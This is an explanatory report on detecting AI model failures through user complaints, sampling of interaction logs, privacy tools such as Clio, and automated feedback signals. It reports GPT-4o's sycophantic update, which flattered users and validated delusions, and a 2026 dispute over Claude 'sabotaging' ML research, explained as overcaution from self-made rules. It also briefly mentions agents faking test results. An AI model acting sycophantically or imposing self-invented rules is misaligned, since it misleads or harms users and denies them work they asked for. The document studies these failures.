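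If unhappy users stop using a tool, complaints can also fall even though the fault remains. In the Google study, engineers whose messages had been more negative in the first four weeks were less likely to use the assistant in the next four, though the correlation was weak (0.15) and people stop using a tool for many reasons.

Sometimes nobody is watching when a model fails. In InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), a Reddit user points out that people notice a drop in quality when they work with an agent directly, but that in an automated pipeline it may stay hidden until several tasks later. By then it may be hard to tell which step went wrong.

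### Anthropic, August to September 2025: complaints with no link to changes

Even when thousands of people run into a fault and many complain, the company may not recognise it. In the summer of 2025, three faults in Anthropic's servers overlapped. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives the following dates:

- 5 August: Anthropic's systems start sending about 0.8 percent of requests for Sonnet 4, one of its models, to servers set up for much longer inputs. The answers from these servers are worse.
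- Early August: Users begin to complain. Anthropic finds it hard to tell their complaints from the normal ups and downs in feedback.
- 25 August: Engineers introduce a wrong setting on some servers. Models occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or make obvious errors in code.
- 26 August: New code for choosing the next word triggers a hidden bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips.
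- 29 August: A routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, sends many more Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong place. Complaints spike.
- 31 August: In the worst hour, 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests go to the wrong servers.
- 2 September: Engineers undo the wrong setting.
- 4 September: They correct the routing and withdraw the new word-choice code from the model Haiku 3.5.
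- 12 September: They withdraw that code from Opus 3 as well, after noticing complaints that fit the compiler bug.
- 18 September: The routing fix reaches the last platform, Amazon's cloud service.

Anthropic opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code during the routing fault had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server, and their follow-up messages tended to go there too. One programmer could therefore have trouble all afternoon while a colleague noticed nothing. Someone who tried to confirm the problem on Amazon's service would almost certainly have failed, because the routing fault affected at most 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests there.

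Anthropic's tests didn't pick up the decline that users were describing. One reason it gives is that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If an agent writes faulty code, sees the error message and corrects the code, it still passes a test that checks only the final result, but the user has waited longer and perhaps lost some confidence in the tool.

The compiler bug was especially hard to diagnose. It appeared or disappeared depending on what the chip had computed just before and whether engineers had turned on their debugging tools, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. A workaround from December 2024 had been accidentally hiding the bug. Engineers removed the workaround in August because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem. They could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4, but they withdrew the new code there too, which was sensible because doing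 so had little downside.

Privacy rules slowed the search as well. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback.

The process failed mainly because nobody could connect the complaints to recent changes. Anthropic knew that complaints were increasing online, but when they spiked on 29 August, staff did not immediately suspect the load-balancing change made that day. To make the connection, a company needs a record of every change, when it took effect and which requests it affected. It also needs to know the time, model and server for each complaint. Staff can then compare complaint rates for requests that went through the changed part with rates for those that didn't. The total number of complaints is a poor guide, because a fault in fewer than one request in 100 barely changes it.

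Anthropic promised tests that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. It also added a check for unexpected characters before release. These measures should catch some faults before users report them. Only one of the promised remedies, better tools for debugging problems that users report, directly addresses the difficulty of tracing reports to their causes. Anthropic asked people to keep sending reports because their descriptions of specific changes had helped it isolate the bugs.

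### Anthropic, March to April 2026: tests unlike real use

Half a year later, Claude Code users complained for about six weeks that the tool had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, traces the complaints to three changes in the product around the model. People who used the models through the API were unaffected.

| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | Effect |
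|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
| Faulty clearing of old reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
| Word limits in the system prompt | 16 April | 20 April | Worse code |

Reasoning effort controls how long the model thinks before it answers. On the high setting, Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program looked frozen, so Anthropic made medium the default. In its tests, medium was slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks. The company explained the change inside the product and made the setting easier to find, but most users kept the default and complained about the results. The tests had measured the trade-off more or less correctly, but Anthropic had misjudged which side users preferred, and it changed its mind because of their complaints.

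The fault in clearing old reasoning was a coding error. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation as a record of why the model made particular edits. Anthropic also stores a processed copy of recent conversations, called a cache, which makes the next request cheaper and faster. The cache expires after an hour without activity, so engineers decided to clear old reasoning at that point to save users the cost of processing it again. The program was supposed to do this once, but after a single long break it did so on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working, but with less and less record of the reasons for its actions.

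Repeatedly clearing the reasoning also made the cached copies useless. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. A support team could easily have filed the complaint "Claude forgets things" under model quality and "my limit runs out too fast" under billing, although the same bug probably caused both.

At first, neither staff use nor Anthropic's tests reproduced the problems. An internal experiment made the bug harder to reproduce, and an unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning suppressed it in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version. The faulty code had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of automated test. The bug appeared only when someone resumed a session after more than an hour away, as users might after a long lunch, and automated tests don't normally include such a break. The engineers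 took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

The word limits in the system prompt were 25 words between tool calls and, in most cases, 100 words in Claude's final answer. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt and ran a broader set of tests to measure each line's effect. One test showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so they removed the limits.

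For the bug and the word limits, Anthropic had tested under conditions that differed from its customers' or on too narrow a range of tasks. Its main remedy is to have more employees use the exact public version of Claude Code. Tibo describes OpenAI doing much the same in October 2025, when it moved all internal use of Codex to the setup its customers had. Anthropic will also run broad tests on each model whenever it changes the system prompt, and it will release changes that might make the model less capable gradually, after a trial period. When Anthropic gave the newer Opus 4.7 the faulty code along with the related code needed for context, the model found the bug, while Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic is therefore letting its automated reviewer see more of the surrounding code.

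Anthropic says users made the repairs possible by using the `/feedback` command or posting "specific, reproducible examples online." The most thorough outside analysis InfoQ describes is Stella Laurenzo's, which covered 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from reading code first to editing it first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all her claims, but the symptoms match. Unlike a complaint that Claude feels less intelligent, her audit gave engineers something to measure.

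The delay also lost Anthropic some goodwill. According to InfoQ, some users felt "gaslit" because the company's first response had implied that nothing was wrong. People who get that answer to an accurate report are probably less likely to send another.

### OpenAI, April 2025: ratings that rewarded the failure

Users were unhappy with Anthropic's faults. A failure that pleases people is harder to find from their feedback, because the ratings go up.

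On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic: it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Complaints soon appeared in public. VentureBeat's *Ex-OpenAI CEO and power users sound alarm over AI sycophancy* named Emmett Shear, who had run OpenAI for 72 hours in 2023, among the critics. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had enough evidence of the problem to change the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

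OpenAI began to undo its sycophantic GPT-4o update three days after completing it, while Anthropic needed 30 days to deploy a fix for its routing fault. OpenAI was probably faster because the update reached everyone who used GPT-4o, so people described the same problem and could compare examples, whereas Anthropic's users had contradicted one another.

The problem started in training. Developers train a model partly by scoring its answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI had added a score based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In its early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that this and other changes, which had each looked helpful alone, had together weakened the main score that kept sycophancy in check. It also mentioned ChatGPT's memory of past conversations as a factor in some cases, so the thumbs data may be only part of the cause.

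OpenAI then ran its standard tests on the update, and the results looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their ratings and behaviour with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly worried about its tone and style, and the launch process included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the A/B test results over the testers' doubts.

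A made-up example shows why the numbers were misleading. Suppose 1,000 people ask whether to put their savings into a weak business idea. An honest answer gets 20 thumbs-up and 15 thumbs-down, while a flattering one gets 40 and 5. Among raters, 57 percent approve of the honest answer and 89 percent approve of the flattering one. Training on those ratings pushes the model towards flattery. An A/B test that counts the same kind of rating will then show an improvement, so it can't serve as an independent check.

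Timing makes this worse because people rate an answer within seconds, and someone who loses their savings over it a year later is unlikely to go back and change the rating. OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first statement on the episode, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

Some warnings had already reached OpenAI in messages that looked like praise. By March 2025, chief executive Sam Altman was receiving emails about conversations in which users had felt understood as never before, according to The Decoder's summary of reporting by the New York Times. But the chatbot was validating delusions and in some cases helping with suicide plans. The Times identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. The emails predate the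 April update, so that update can't explain all of this harm. They also show that staff who sort messages into complaints and compliments can mistake a report of a serious failure for a compliment.

OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It added sycophancy tests to its launch process, gave more weight to hands-on testing and planned an optional early phase for users who want to give direct feedback. It also promised to announce even subtle updates, which should help people connect a change in behaviour with a date. The most important change is the power to stop a launch because of testers' doubts, but it works only if managers use it when test results look good. They had that choice in April 2025 and went ahead with the launch.

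### Complaints that a model is "getting worse"

A wave of complaints may have a hidden fault behind it, as in these cases, but many developers would say that users often imagine a decline, or that their tasks have become harder. There seems to be no published count of how often each explanation is right.

The best evidence for the sceptics is the Codex investigation of October 2025, which found several smaller problems but no single large cause. Complaints had increased around the launch of GPT-5-Codex in September, but OpenAI saw no decline in its own use or its main product statistics. Tibo says a team spent a week doing nothing but proposing possible causes and testing them one by one. They tested every version of the tool from 0.40 onwards and reviewed more than 100 changes to the software that passes requests to the model. They also checked whether the rate at which users came back each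 hour varied with the model, software version, operating system, hardware or time of day. Neither turning on web search nor two months of changes to the prompt had caused a decline.

Part of the explanation was that people were connecting Codex to more outside tools, and more of their sessions grew long enough to trigger the summaries that hurt accuracy. Some complaints described the symptom correctly but were easy to misread. Users said tasks took too long, while OpenAI's measurements showed that response times had improved. In some sessions, the model was retrying tasks and allowing more time for each attempt.

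The team also missed at least one fault. Fitch's *Ghost in the Codex Machine* describes a bug present in the public version since 1 October 2025. As a security measure, Codex deleted settings that tell other programs where to find their software libraries. Some numerical programs then switched to much slower methods without any error message. Codex deleted the settings before its logging started, so the logs did not record the deletion. In Fitch's test, one calculation took 2.71 seconds instead of 0.24.

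Fitch, an outside developer, reported the bug on 8 January 2026 with its cause, a way to reproduce it and his measurements. OpenAI merged a fix the next day. This is his own account, on a page partly aimed at recruiters, though it reproduces release notes in which OpenAI thanks him. The bug affected only certain setups and slowed down programs that the model ran, so it can't account for most of the complaints that autumn. But it had gone unfixed for three months, despite a week of full-time searching, before Fitch showed OpenAI how to reproduce it.

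Most complaints look nothing like his. In the OpenAI forum thread *Codex is rapidly degrading*, people describe a frozen editor, ask whether there is an outage, say that the tool was better before its general release, or add "Me too." Another thread, *GPT 5 & 5.1 (and 5.2) Codex quality degrading*, opens with "Maybe it's me". The poster says that rival tools answer the same question in under 30 seconds while Codex takes five minutes, but the opening complaint doesn't include the question, which developers would need to make use of the comparison.

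Users can also correctly notice a problem but misidentify its cause. *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’* (Pearl, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the startup founder Pietro Schirano claimed that Claude models sabotage machine learning research. Anthropic spokesperson Edwin Wee Arbus replied that the company doesn't degrade answers about AI research when it serves them, but that it had limited some AI research skills when training its model Fable 5.2. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Claude сам собі вигадує правила*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Arbus also acknowledged that the earlier Fable 5 had a bug in its first two days, which Anthropic quickly fixed. He also said that during long tasks Claude sometimes sticks too rigidly to rules it has made up for itself, which he called overcaution.

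If Arbus is right, the word "sabotage" covered both a deliberate limit on the model and a failure, and perhaps an old bug as well. Someone handling such reports should record what the model did separately from the user's theory about why the model did it. Schirano's evidence included Claude admitting to a "mistake" when he confronted it. Drew Breunig, founder of the company Cmpnd, replied that this proves nothing, because a model will almost always apologise after a failed session, even if its decision was correct.

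## Collecting interaction data: consent, privacy and what to record

A record of the commands a model ran is much better evidence of what it did than the model's apology, and it can settle a dispute. A company has that record only if it chose to keep it. Before anyone can search interaction logs for failures, the company has to decide which events to record, how many conversations to keep and for how long, who may read them, and what to ask users to agree to.

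### What to record

The text of the conversation is the obvious place to start, but it leaves out much of what an engineer needs.

| Event | Failures it helps to find | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | False answers, ignored instructions, corrections typed into the chat | Hold much of the private material |
| Tool calls and their output | Deleted files, faked test results | Output can include whole documents or passwords |
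| The user's edits to the model's work | Text or code that the user had to rewrite | People also edit good drafts |
| Retries and rephrased requests | Answers that missed the point | Some people just want another version |
| Abandoned sessions | Tasks the user gave up on | Satisfied users also stop typing |
| Model version, settings and server | Faults that began with a change | Little use without a dated list of changes |

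Records of the model version, settings and server take up very little space and reveal little about the user. A platform that is wary of storing text could keep these records and a count of retries for every request, and keep full conversations only for a sample. Staff could then see that retries had doubled on one group of servers, even if they couldn't read the conversations to find out what had gone wrong.

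Recording also has to begin early enough, or it will miss faults like the Codex bug that slowed down numerical programs.

### Random, stratified and triggered samples

If a platform keeps everything, staff can look up any conversation that a user later complains about. But a breach would also expose more private data, and nobody can read everything the platform keeps. One compromise is to keep everything briefly and study a sample.

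In a random sample, every conversation has the same chance of selection, so the share of failures in the sample estimates their prevalence. However, a random sample can miss rare failures. If a failure occurs in a share *p* of conversations, a sample needs about 3 ÷ *p* conversations for a 95 percent chance of containing at least one case. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI in which 100,000 conversations are enough to catch a failure that occurs in about 0.003 percent of them. A failure that occurs once in two million conversations would require a sample of about six million.

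Stratified sampling helps when failures concentrate in a small part of the traffic. Suppose a platform handles 990,000 chats and 10,000 agent sessions a day. A random sample of 2,000 would contain only about 20 agent sessions, so the team draws 1,000 from each group instead. It finds 5 failures among the chats (0.5 percent) and 50 among the agent sessions (5 percent). To get the rate for all traffic, the team weights each rate by its group's share, which gives 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 5 = 0.545 percent. Dividing the 55 failures by 2,000 without weighting would give 2.75 percent, about five times too high.

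Triggered sampling keeps every conversation that contains a particular sign, such as a thumbs-down or a command that deletes a folder. Staff find far more failures per hour of reading this way, but can't tell how common those failures are. Suppose users give a thumbs-down in 10,000 of 10 million conversations, and staff find an invented citation in 3,000 of those. They would see the same complaints whether only those 3,000 conversations contained an invented citation and every user complained, or a million did and hardly anyone noticed.

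Staff can distinguish these cases by reading a random sample. If they read 2,000 random conversations and find invented citations in 40, the prevalence is about 2 percent, or about 200,000 conversations. Of those, about 1.5 percent drew a thumbs-down. That reporting rate can't be applied to other failures, because people notice a missing folder much more readily than a false footnote. A platform that relies on triggers should therefore also keep a small random sample of the conversations that set off none of them, and weight the two groups as in the stratified example.

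Even a random sample requires choosing what to draw. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's system for studying how people use Claude. The researchers sometimes drew conversations at random. At other times they drew the model's answers at random and kept only the latest one from each conversation, which favours long conversations. Suppose half of all conversations have one answer and fail 10 percent of the time, while the other half have five answers and fail 30 percent of the time. Drawing conversations gives a failure rate of 20 percent, and drawing answers gives about 27 percent.

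When they sampled answers, each transcript also ended at the sampled answer. This matters little for a study of topics, but it is a serious loss for finding failures, because the user may say in the next message that the answer was wrong.

### How long to keep it, and on what consent

Under Anthropic's terms, how long data is kept depends on consent. The company's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) sets the retention periods for individual accounts, and its *How long do you store my organization's data?* covers the API.

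| Data | How long Anthropic keeps it |
|---|---|
| Individual's chats, training allowed | Five years |
| Individual's chats, training refused | 30 days |
| Feedback on Claude's answers | Five years |
| API requests and answers | 30 days, with exceptions |

When a user deletes a chat, Anthropic removes it from its storage within 30 days, according to the company's *How long do you store my data?*. For organisations' accounts, Anthropic keeps chats that its safety software flags as breaking the rules for up to two years, and the software's scores for up to seven years.

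Thirty days of logs is often too little to diagnose a bug. The Codex bug went unfixed for over three months, so if the logs only went back 30 days, engineers would have ended up with nothing from before the bug to compare with. A company can partly solve this by keeping daily totals, such as retries per model version, after it deletes the conversations.

Anthropic presented the 2025 terms as giving users a choice. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, described them as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because Anthropic had previously trained on chats only if users turned the setting on and would now do so unless they turned it off. Both descriptions are fair, since existing users had to make a selection in a pop-up by 8 October 2025 to keep using Claude. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, the July 2026 privacy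 policy is still opt-out and in some cases allows training on the chats of users who have opted out. Anthropic doesn't use incognito chats to improve Claude.

An opt-out system collects more conversations than an opt-in one, but it provides weaker evidence of consent, because someone who left a training setting on may not have considered that an engineer could read their chat. Any consent system also skews the logs, because people who discuss their health or a client's lawsuit are probably the most likely to refuse.

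Business traffic is the largest gap in this data. Like OpenAI, Anthropic does not train on commercial customers' data by default, and some of those customers have zero-retention agreements. The published Clio results also exclude business customers. If a bank's chatbot gives wrong advice about overdrafts, the model's developer may have deleted the conversation within a month or never stored it. The bank therefore needs its own logs, kept under its own agreement with its customers, to report the failure in a usable form.

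### Privacy measures, step by step

A platform can reduce what its staff learn about individuals in several steps:

1. Remove identifiers. Software replaces names, addresses and account numbers with placeholders. If it uses the same placeholder for the same person throughout, an engineer can still follow the story. This doesn't make a conversation anonymous, because "the only vet in the village" identifies someone without a name.
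2. Let software do the reading. A language model answers fixed questions about each conversation, and staff see the answers but not the conversation.
3. Set a minimum group size. Staff see a pattern only if enough people share it. The minimum has to apply to accounts as well as conversations, since one person can have hundreds of conversations.
4. Let the user's own report open access. Someone who reports a failure can agree to let an engineer read that conversation. The form should show what it will send, since the conversation may include something private that the user typed an hour earlier.

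Clio, which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights, combines automated reading with minimum group sizes. One of the conversations that Tamkin and colleagues use to illustrate it comes from a public dataset. The user asked, in broken English, how to reduce the load on a graphics chip while training a language model. Clio handled it as follows:

1. Extract attributes: Claude summarised the request in one sentence. Its instructions for this step are to leave out private details. Clio can also extract other attributes, such as the language or the number of turns.
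2. Group similar conversations: a program turned the summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. An algorithm called k-means then put the conversation in a group with others whose numbers were close.
3. Suppress small groups: Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. Summarise the rest: Claude read a sample of the summaries in the group and wrote a title, which in this case was about technical guidance on developing language models.
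5. Check the result: another prompt has Claude look for private information in each group's description, and Clio removes the groups where it finds any.

Clio then arranges the groups into broader categories, which analysts can browse. Tamkin and colleagues estimated the cost at about $49 for 100,000 conversations at 2024 prices.

The title doesn't show whether the advice about the graphics chip worked. To look for failures, an analyst has to ask a different question in the first step, such as whether the user corrected the assistant.

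### How well Clio works, and what it misses

Tamkin and colleagues tested the sorting by having Claude write 19,476 artificial chats on known topics in 15 languages. Clio put 94 percent of them in the correct category out of 20, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. It sorted 84 percent correctly in a second set about harmful subjects. People also compared 200 real conversations with their summaries and judged 96 percent of the summaries accurate. Most of the mistakes were in long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some requests.

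An automated privacy check of 5,000 conversations found private information in about 10 percent of the raw conversations, 1.5 percent of the individual summaries and none of the group descriptions. The checker was a language model, Claude, which had been right on 98 percent of 1,237 test examples. Claude also wrote the summaries, so the checker could miss some of the same private information that the summarizer missed.

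Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to compare Claude's rating of how worrying each group of conversations was with how often Anthropic's safety software had flagged it. They found that the software was wrongly flagging requests for help with CVs, ordinary programming questions related to security, and conversations about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. Many users run into failures like these, but few would bother to report them.

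Clio is less suited to finding rare failures, as Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge. If the minimum group is 50 conversations and the sample is a million, a failure has to occur in at least one conversation in 20,000 to form its own group. At that rate, k-means would also have to put every case together. A deletion that happens once in two million conversations would probably not be in the sample. When Anthropic uses Clio to investigate abuse, it drops the minimum sizes and the final privacy check, can trace results to accounts, and restricts access to the results to a few authorised staff. A search for rare but severe failures would need similar exceptions.

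The 94 percent figure also doesn't measure how well Clio recognises failures. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that it applies to topics, not to judgements of the model's behaviour. If Claude is asked what went wrong in each conversation, it will find something wrong in all of them, so the question needs a "nothing notable" option. Group titles also tend to overstate problems and may label ordinary agreement with the user as "uncritical sycophancy". Two runs on the same data produce different groups, so a group's size is a poor measure of prevalence. To measure prevalence, Anthropic recommends sorting conversations into fixed categories.

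### Public collections of conversations

Researchers outside AI companies mostly work with conversations that people have agreed to share. WildChat contains a million conversations, collected between April 2023 and May 2024 through a website that offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers asked users for permission to publish their chats with identifying details removed. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains another million conversations, with more than 25 models, from a site where people compare chatbots.

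Neither WildChat nor LMSYS looks much like ordinary work. Tamkin and colleagues found that many WildChat users wanted prompts for the image generator Midjourney, while LMSYS users often tested what the models could or would do. Sheahan and Carroll sampled about 100,000 WildChat conversations and found that 67 percent had at most two user messages and 3 percent consisted of a single greeting. They still found WildChat a useful rough substitute for private traffic in ordinary chat, but much less useful for agent traffic.

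ShareLM is a browser plug-in that lets people contribute chats from the services they already use, and they can review a chat before sharing it. These chats are closer to everyday use, but they come only from people who install the plug-in.

The transcripts in these collections usually come without a record of what the user was trying to do or whether they succeeded. A researcher reading a plausible answer about tax law, for example, can't tell whether it led the user to file an incorrect return.

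### MonitrLLM: asking what the user wanted

*MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser extension that collects ChatGPT conversations along with users' own accounts of them. After a conversation, the user opens a form, describes the interaction, its purpose and how it went, then pastes in a share link and rates their satisfaction from 1 to 5. The system fetches the transcript and stores it with the answers under a random identifier. Users don't need an account, and they can view or delete their submissions at any time. Other groups can change the questions and run the system on their own servers.

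In a two-week pilot, 26 students at one American university submitted 206 reports. Ojewale and colleagues had to drop 12 because the share links had stopped working, leaving 194 conversations from 25 students. A system could avoid this loss by copying each transcript immediately. Two researchers coded each conversation independently and then resolved their disagreements. They counted a conversation as a failure only if the student's comments or rating indicated that it hadn't met the student's goal.

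Mean satisfaction was 4.19 out of 5, yet 45 conversations failed, a rate that Ojewale and colleagues give as 23.1 percent. Even the failed conversations had a mean rating of 3.02. One student sent 16 follow-up messages and rated the conversation 4, but wrote that the answers were wrong about 10 percent of the time. A developer with only the rating would have counted this conversation as a success, and the researchers saw no sign of failure in the transcript either.

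Conversations with follow-up messages failed 30 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for those without. A company that measures engagement by conversation length may therefore be counting people who are stuck. Length probably doesn't cause most of these failures, since people write again when the first answer was bad, and some tasks, such as debugging, are both long and difficult.

The samples are too small for a precise ratio. The percentages correspond to about 36 failures in 119 longer conversations and 9 in 75 short ones. If every conversation were independent, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere between 1.3 and 4.9. The real uncertainty is greater because each student contributed several conversations.

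The 23.1 percent comes from conversations the students chose to submit, so it isn't a failure rate for ChatGPT, or even for these students. The instructions asked for conversations worth reflecting on and ruled out sensitive ones. The researchers encouraged at least one report a day, which would have produced 364 reports from 26 people, but they received fewer, so many conversations went unreported. Ojewale and colleagues suggest adding an optional mode that captures a random share of conversations, which would show how far the chosen ones differ from the rest.

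Unlike a thumbs-down, the form records the purpose and the outcome, but it has no field for the model version or settings, which makes it less useful to developers.

### Wider access against users' privacy

Engineers and outside researchers both have good reasons to want more access to user conversations. Anthropic has said its privacy controls slowed its search for the server faults of 2025. Outside researchers who want to check a developer's claims about its failure rates generally can't see the conversations behind those claims.

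As a compromise, Anthropic (2026) let three research groups, from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR, write their own questions for Clio. Each group received results from about 250,000 conversations, but not the conversations themselves. The work was slow and took a lot of staff time, partly because of the privacy reviews. Mistakes were hard to catch because nobody could read the underlying chats. The groups tested their questions on WildChat first, but some that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. Anthropic withheld the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that faulty wording had distorted them.

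Critics think even summaries reveal too much. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a copy of Clio on their own computers, using artificial medical chats mixed with real ones from WildChat. They recovered the patient's illness in up to 65 percent of cases, and the automated privacy check failed to detect major leaks. They argue that combining imperfect filters isn't enough and that such systems need formal guarantees. Differential privacy, the best-known kind, puts a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change the published result.

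Anthropic considers such attacks possible but far too difficult to be worth the reward. It draws each sample at random from a huge number of conversations and publishes the sample's dates only after the study. It also hired privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's results. They failed, although they linked one group to a popular open-source project. Annamalai and colleagues reply that this audit assumed too weak an attacker, since outside researchers and their acquaintances may learn a study's details in advance.

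The experiment shows that Clio's protections can all fail at once, but it doesn't show that anyone has extracted a real user's secrets. The risk probably depends most on how many people know a study's design before it runs, and that number will become harder to control as Anthropic admits more researchers.

Stronger privacy would also make Clio worse at finding failures. After the audit, Anthropic said it would substantially raise the minimum number of users per group, which will hide more uncommon problems. Tamkin and colleagues considered differential privacy hard to apply to written descriptions. Because it hides any one person's influence on the results, it would also tend to hide a failure that only three people have seen.

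Summaries are therefore a reasonable way to study common failures, but for rare ones engineers need whole transcripts from people who have agreed to share them. A product could ask for that agreement right after a failure. For example, if a coding agent runs a command that empties a folder, the program could ask the user whether an engineer may read the session, and a user who has just lost files has a good reason to agree.

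## Finding failures in interaction logs

A program can search the logs for commands that empty folders, but many failures leave no such trace. To find those among millions of conversations, a team has to search for indirect signs and then check what the search turns up. A workable order is:

1. Choose signals: decide what the failure would leave in the log, such as a repeated request or an error from a tool.
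2. Flag conversations: run cheap rules or a small model over all the traffic.
3. Confirm: have a stronger classifier, usually a larger language model, reread only the flagged conversations.
4. Group: put together the conversations that seem to show the same problem.
5. Read a sample: have people read some conversations from each group, and some that the software rejected.
6. Estimate prevalence: work out how common the failure is in all traffic, allowing for the software's mistakes.

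### Signals and what they can mistake

Most signals come from what the user does after a bad answer, and each has an innocent explanation.

| Signal | What the log shows | What else it can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating | The same request again | The user wants another version |
| Rephrasing | A similar request in new words | The user changed their mind, or has a series of similar tasks |
| Correcting | "No, I meant the other folder" | The user gave the wrong folder the first time |
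| Complaining | "This isn't helpful" | The answer was correct but unwelcome |
| Giving up | "Never mind", or no further message | The user has what they need |
| Tool error | A failed command or search | The agent tried something else and succeeded |

*UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) looked for signals like these in 40,000 sessions with a popular Chinese AI assistant, whose users had agreed to share their logs. It counted a message as a repeat or a rephrasing if its wording closely resembled the user's previous message, and used fixed lists of phrases to find complaints and dismissals. It also counted "skims", where the user replied within 30 seconds and took less than 0.15 seconds per character of the answer. A language model then checked the matches.

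| Signal | Times found |
|---|---|
| Repeat | 10,337 |
| Rephrase | 4,773 |
| Skim | 756 |
| Complaint | 199 |
| Dismissal | 187 |
| Dislike button | 65 |

There were 159 repeats for every dislike, but Hong and colleagues don't report how often the rules were right. People also use this assistant for role-play and small talk, where they may repeat a request because they enjoy it. Even if only one repeat in ten followed a failure, repeats would still reveal about 16 times as many failures as the button. The researchers set the thresholds for skimming by looking at what people did just before they clicked "dislike", so the thresholds may not work as well for people who never click it, who may behave differently.

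The end of a conversation is especially worth checking for failures. In a separate sample of 2,000 complaints, more than 83 percent of the conversations ended right after the assistant's poor reply to the complaint.

### Having a language model look for feedback

A list of angry phrases won't catch "Could you label y-axis in this plot?", although the question shows that the plot had no label. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, sorted such messages into five types taken from earlier work:

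- The user rephrases the request.
- The user says that the answer is wrong but not how to fix it.
- The user says that it is wrong and supplies a correction.
- The user asks for something that the answer left out.
- The user praises the answer.

Researchers labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS. Two of them independently labelled about half of the conversations. Their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback and 0.60 on its exact type.

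GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, then searched for the same feedback. Its recall was 35.9 percent and its precision 61.1 percent, so for every 100 messages that contained feedback, it found 36 and raised about 23 false alarms. An older prompt raised fewer false alarms but found only 27. The new prompt's precision was 100 percent on an easier set of messages because every message in that set was feedback, which made false alarms impossible. Newer models would probably do better. Precision in ordinary traffic could still be lower, because the LMSYS conversations came from a collection in which researchers had already found feedback.

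Liu and colleagues found that most user complaints were not about refusals, which made up less than 3 percent of answers whether the user's reaction was negative, positive or neither. Some users praised the model for complying with a request it should have refused, so a search for safety failures should include answers that users praised.

It is harder for software to detect dissatisfaction that users felt but may not have expressed. Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, using 107 ChatGPT dialogues in which the users themselves had marked the answers that dissatisfied them. Of the 824 user messages, 17.8 percent followed such an answer. They scored each method by its precision averaged over all levels of recall, so random guessing would score about 17.8 percent. The best methods scored about 33 percent and GPT-5.1 about 26 percent.

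The signal is real but too weak to use alone. The sample is small, and a small language model that saw only ChatGPT's answer, without the user's reaction, scored 32 percent, almost as high as the best methods. In one dialogue, the GPT models mistook a change of subject for annoyance when the user pasted a line of code after an answer about searching a server. In another, a user who had asked for an Instagram profile text replied only "SHORTER". Some methods recognised this more easily when they could compare it with the user's previous message. One method that looks for unusual messages improved from 20 to 33 percent with that comparison.

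### Combining signals and tracing the cause

A conversation often contains several signals, so a team needs a rule for combining them. Zhao, Misra and Pandey (2026), in *TRACE*, describe a system developed at Amazon. A language model looks for eight signals and gives each a confidence between 0 and 1, which the program multiplies by a fixed weight:

| Weight | Signals |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | Tool failures, corrections |
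| 0.8 | Redirecting the conversation, asking for clarification, repeating |
| 0.5 | Negative feeling, drifting off the subject, giving up |

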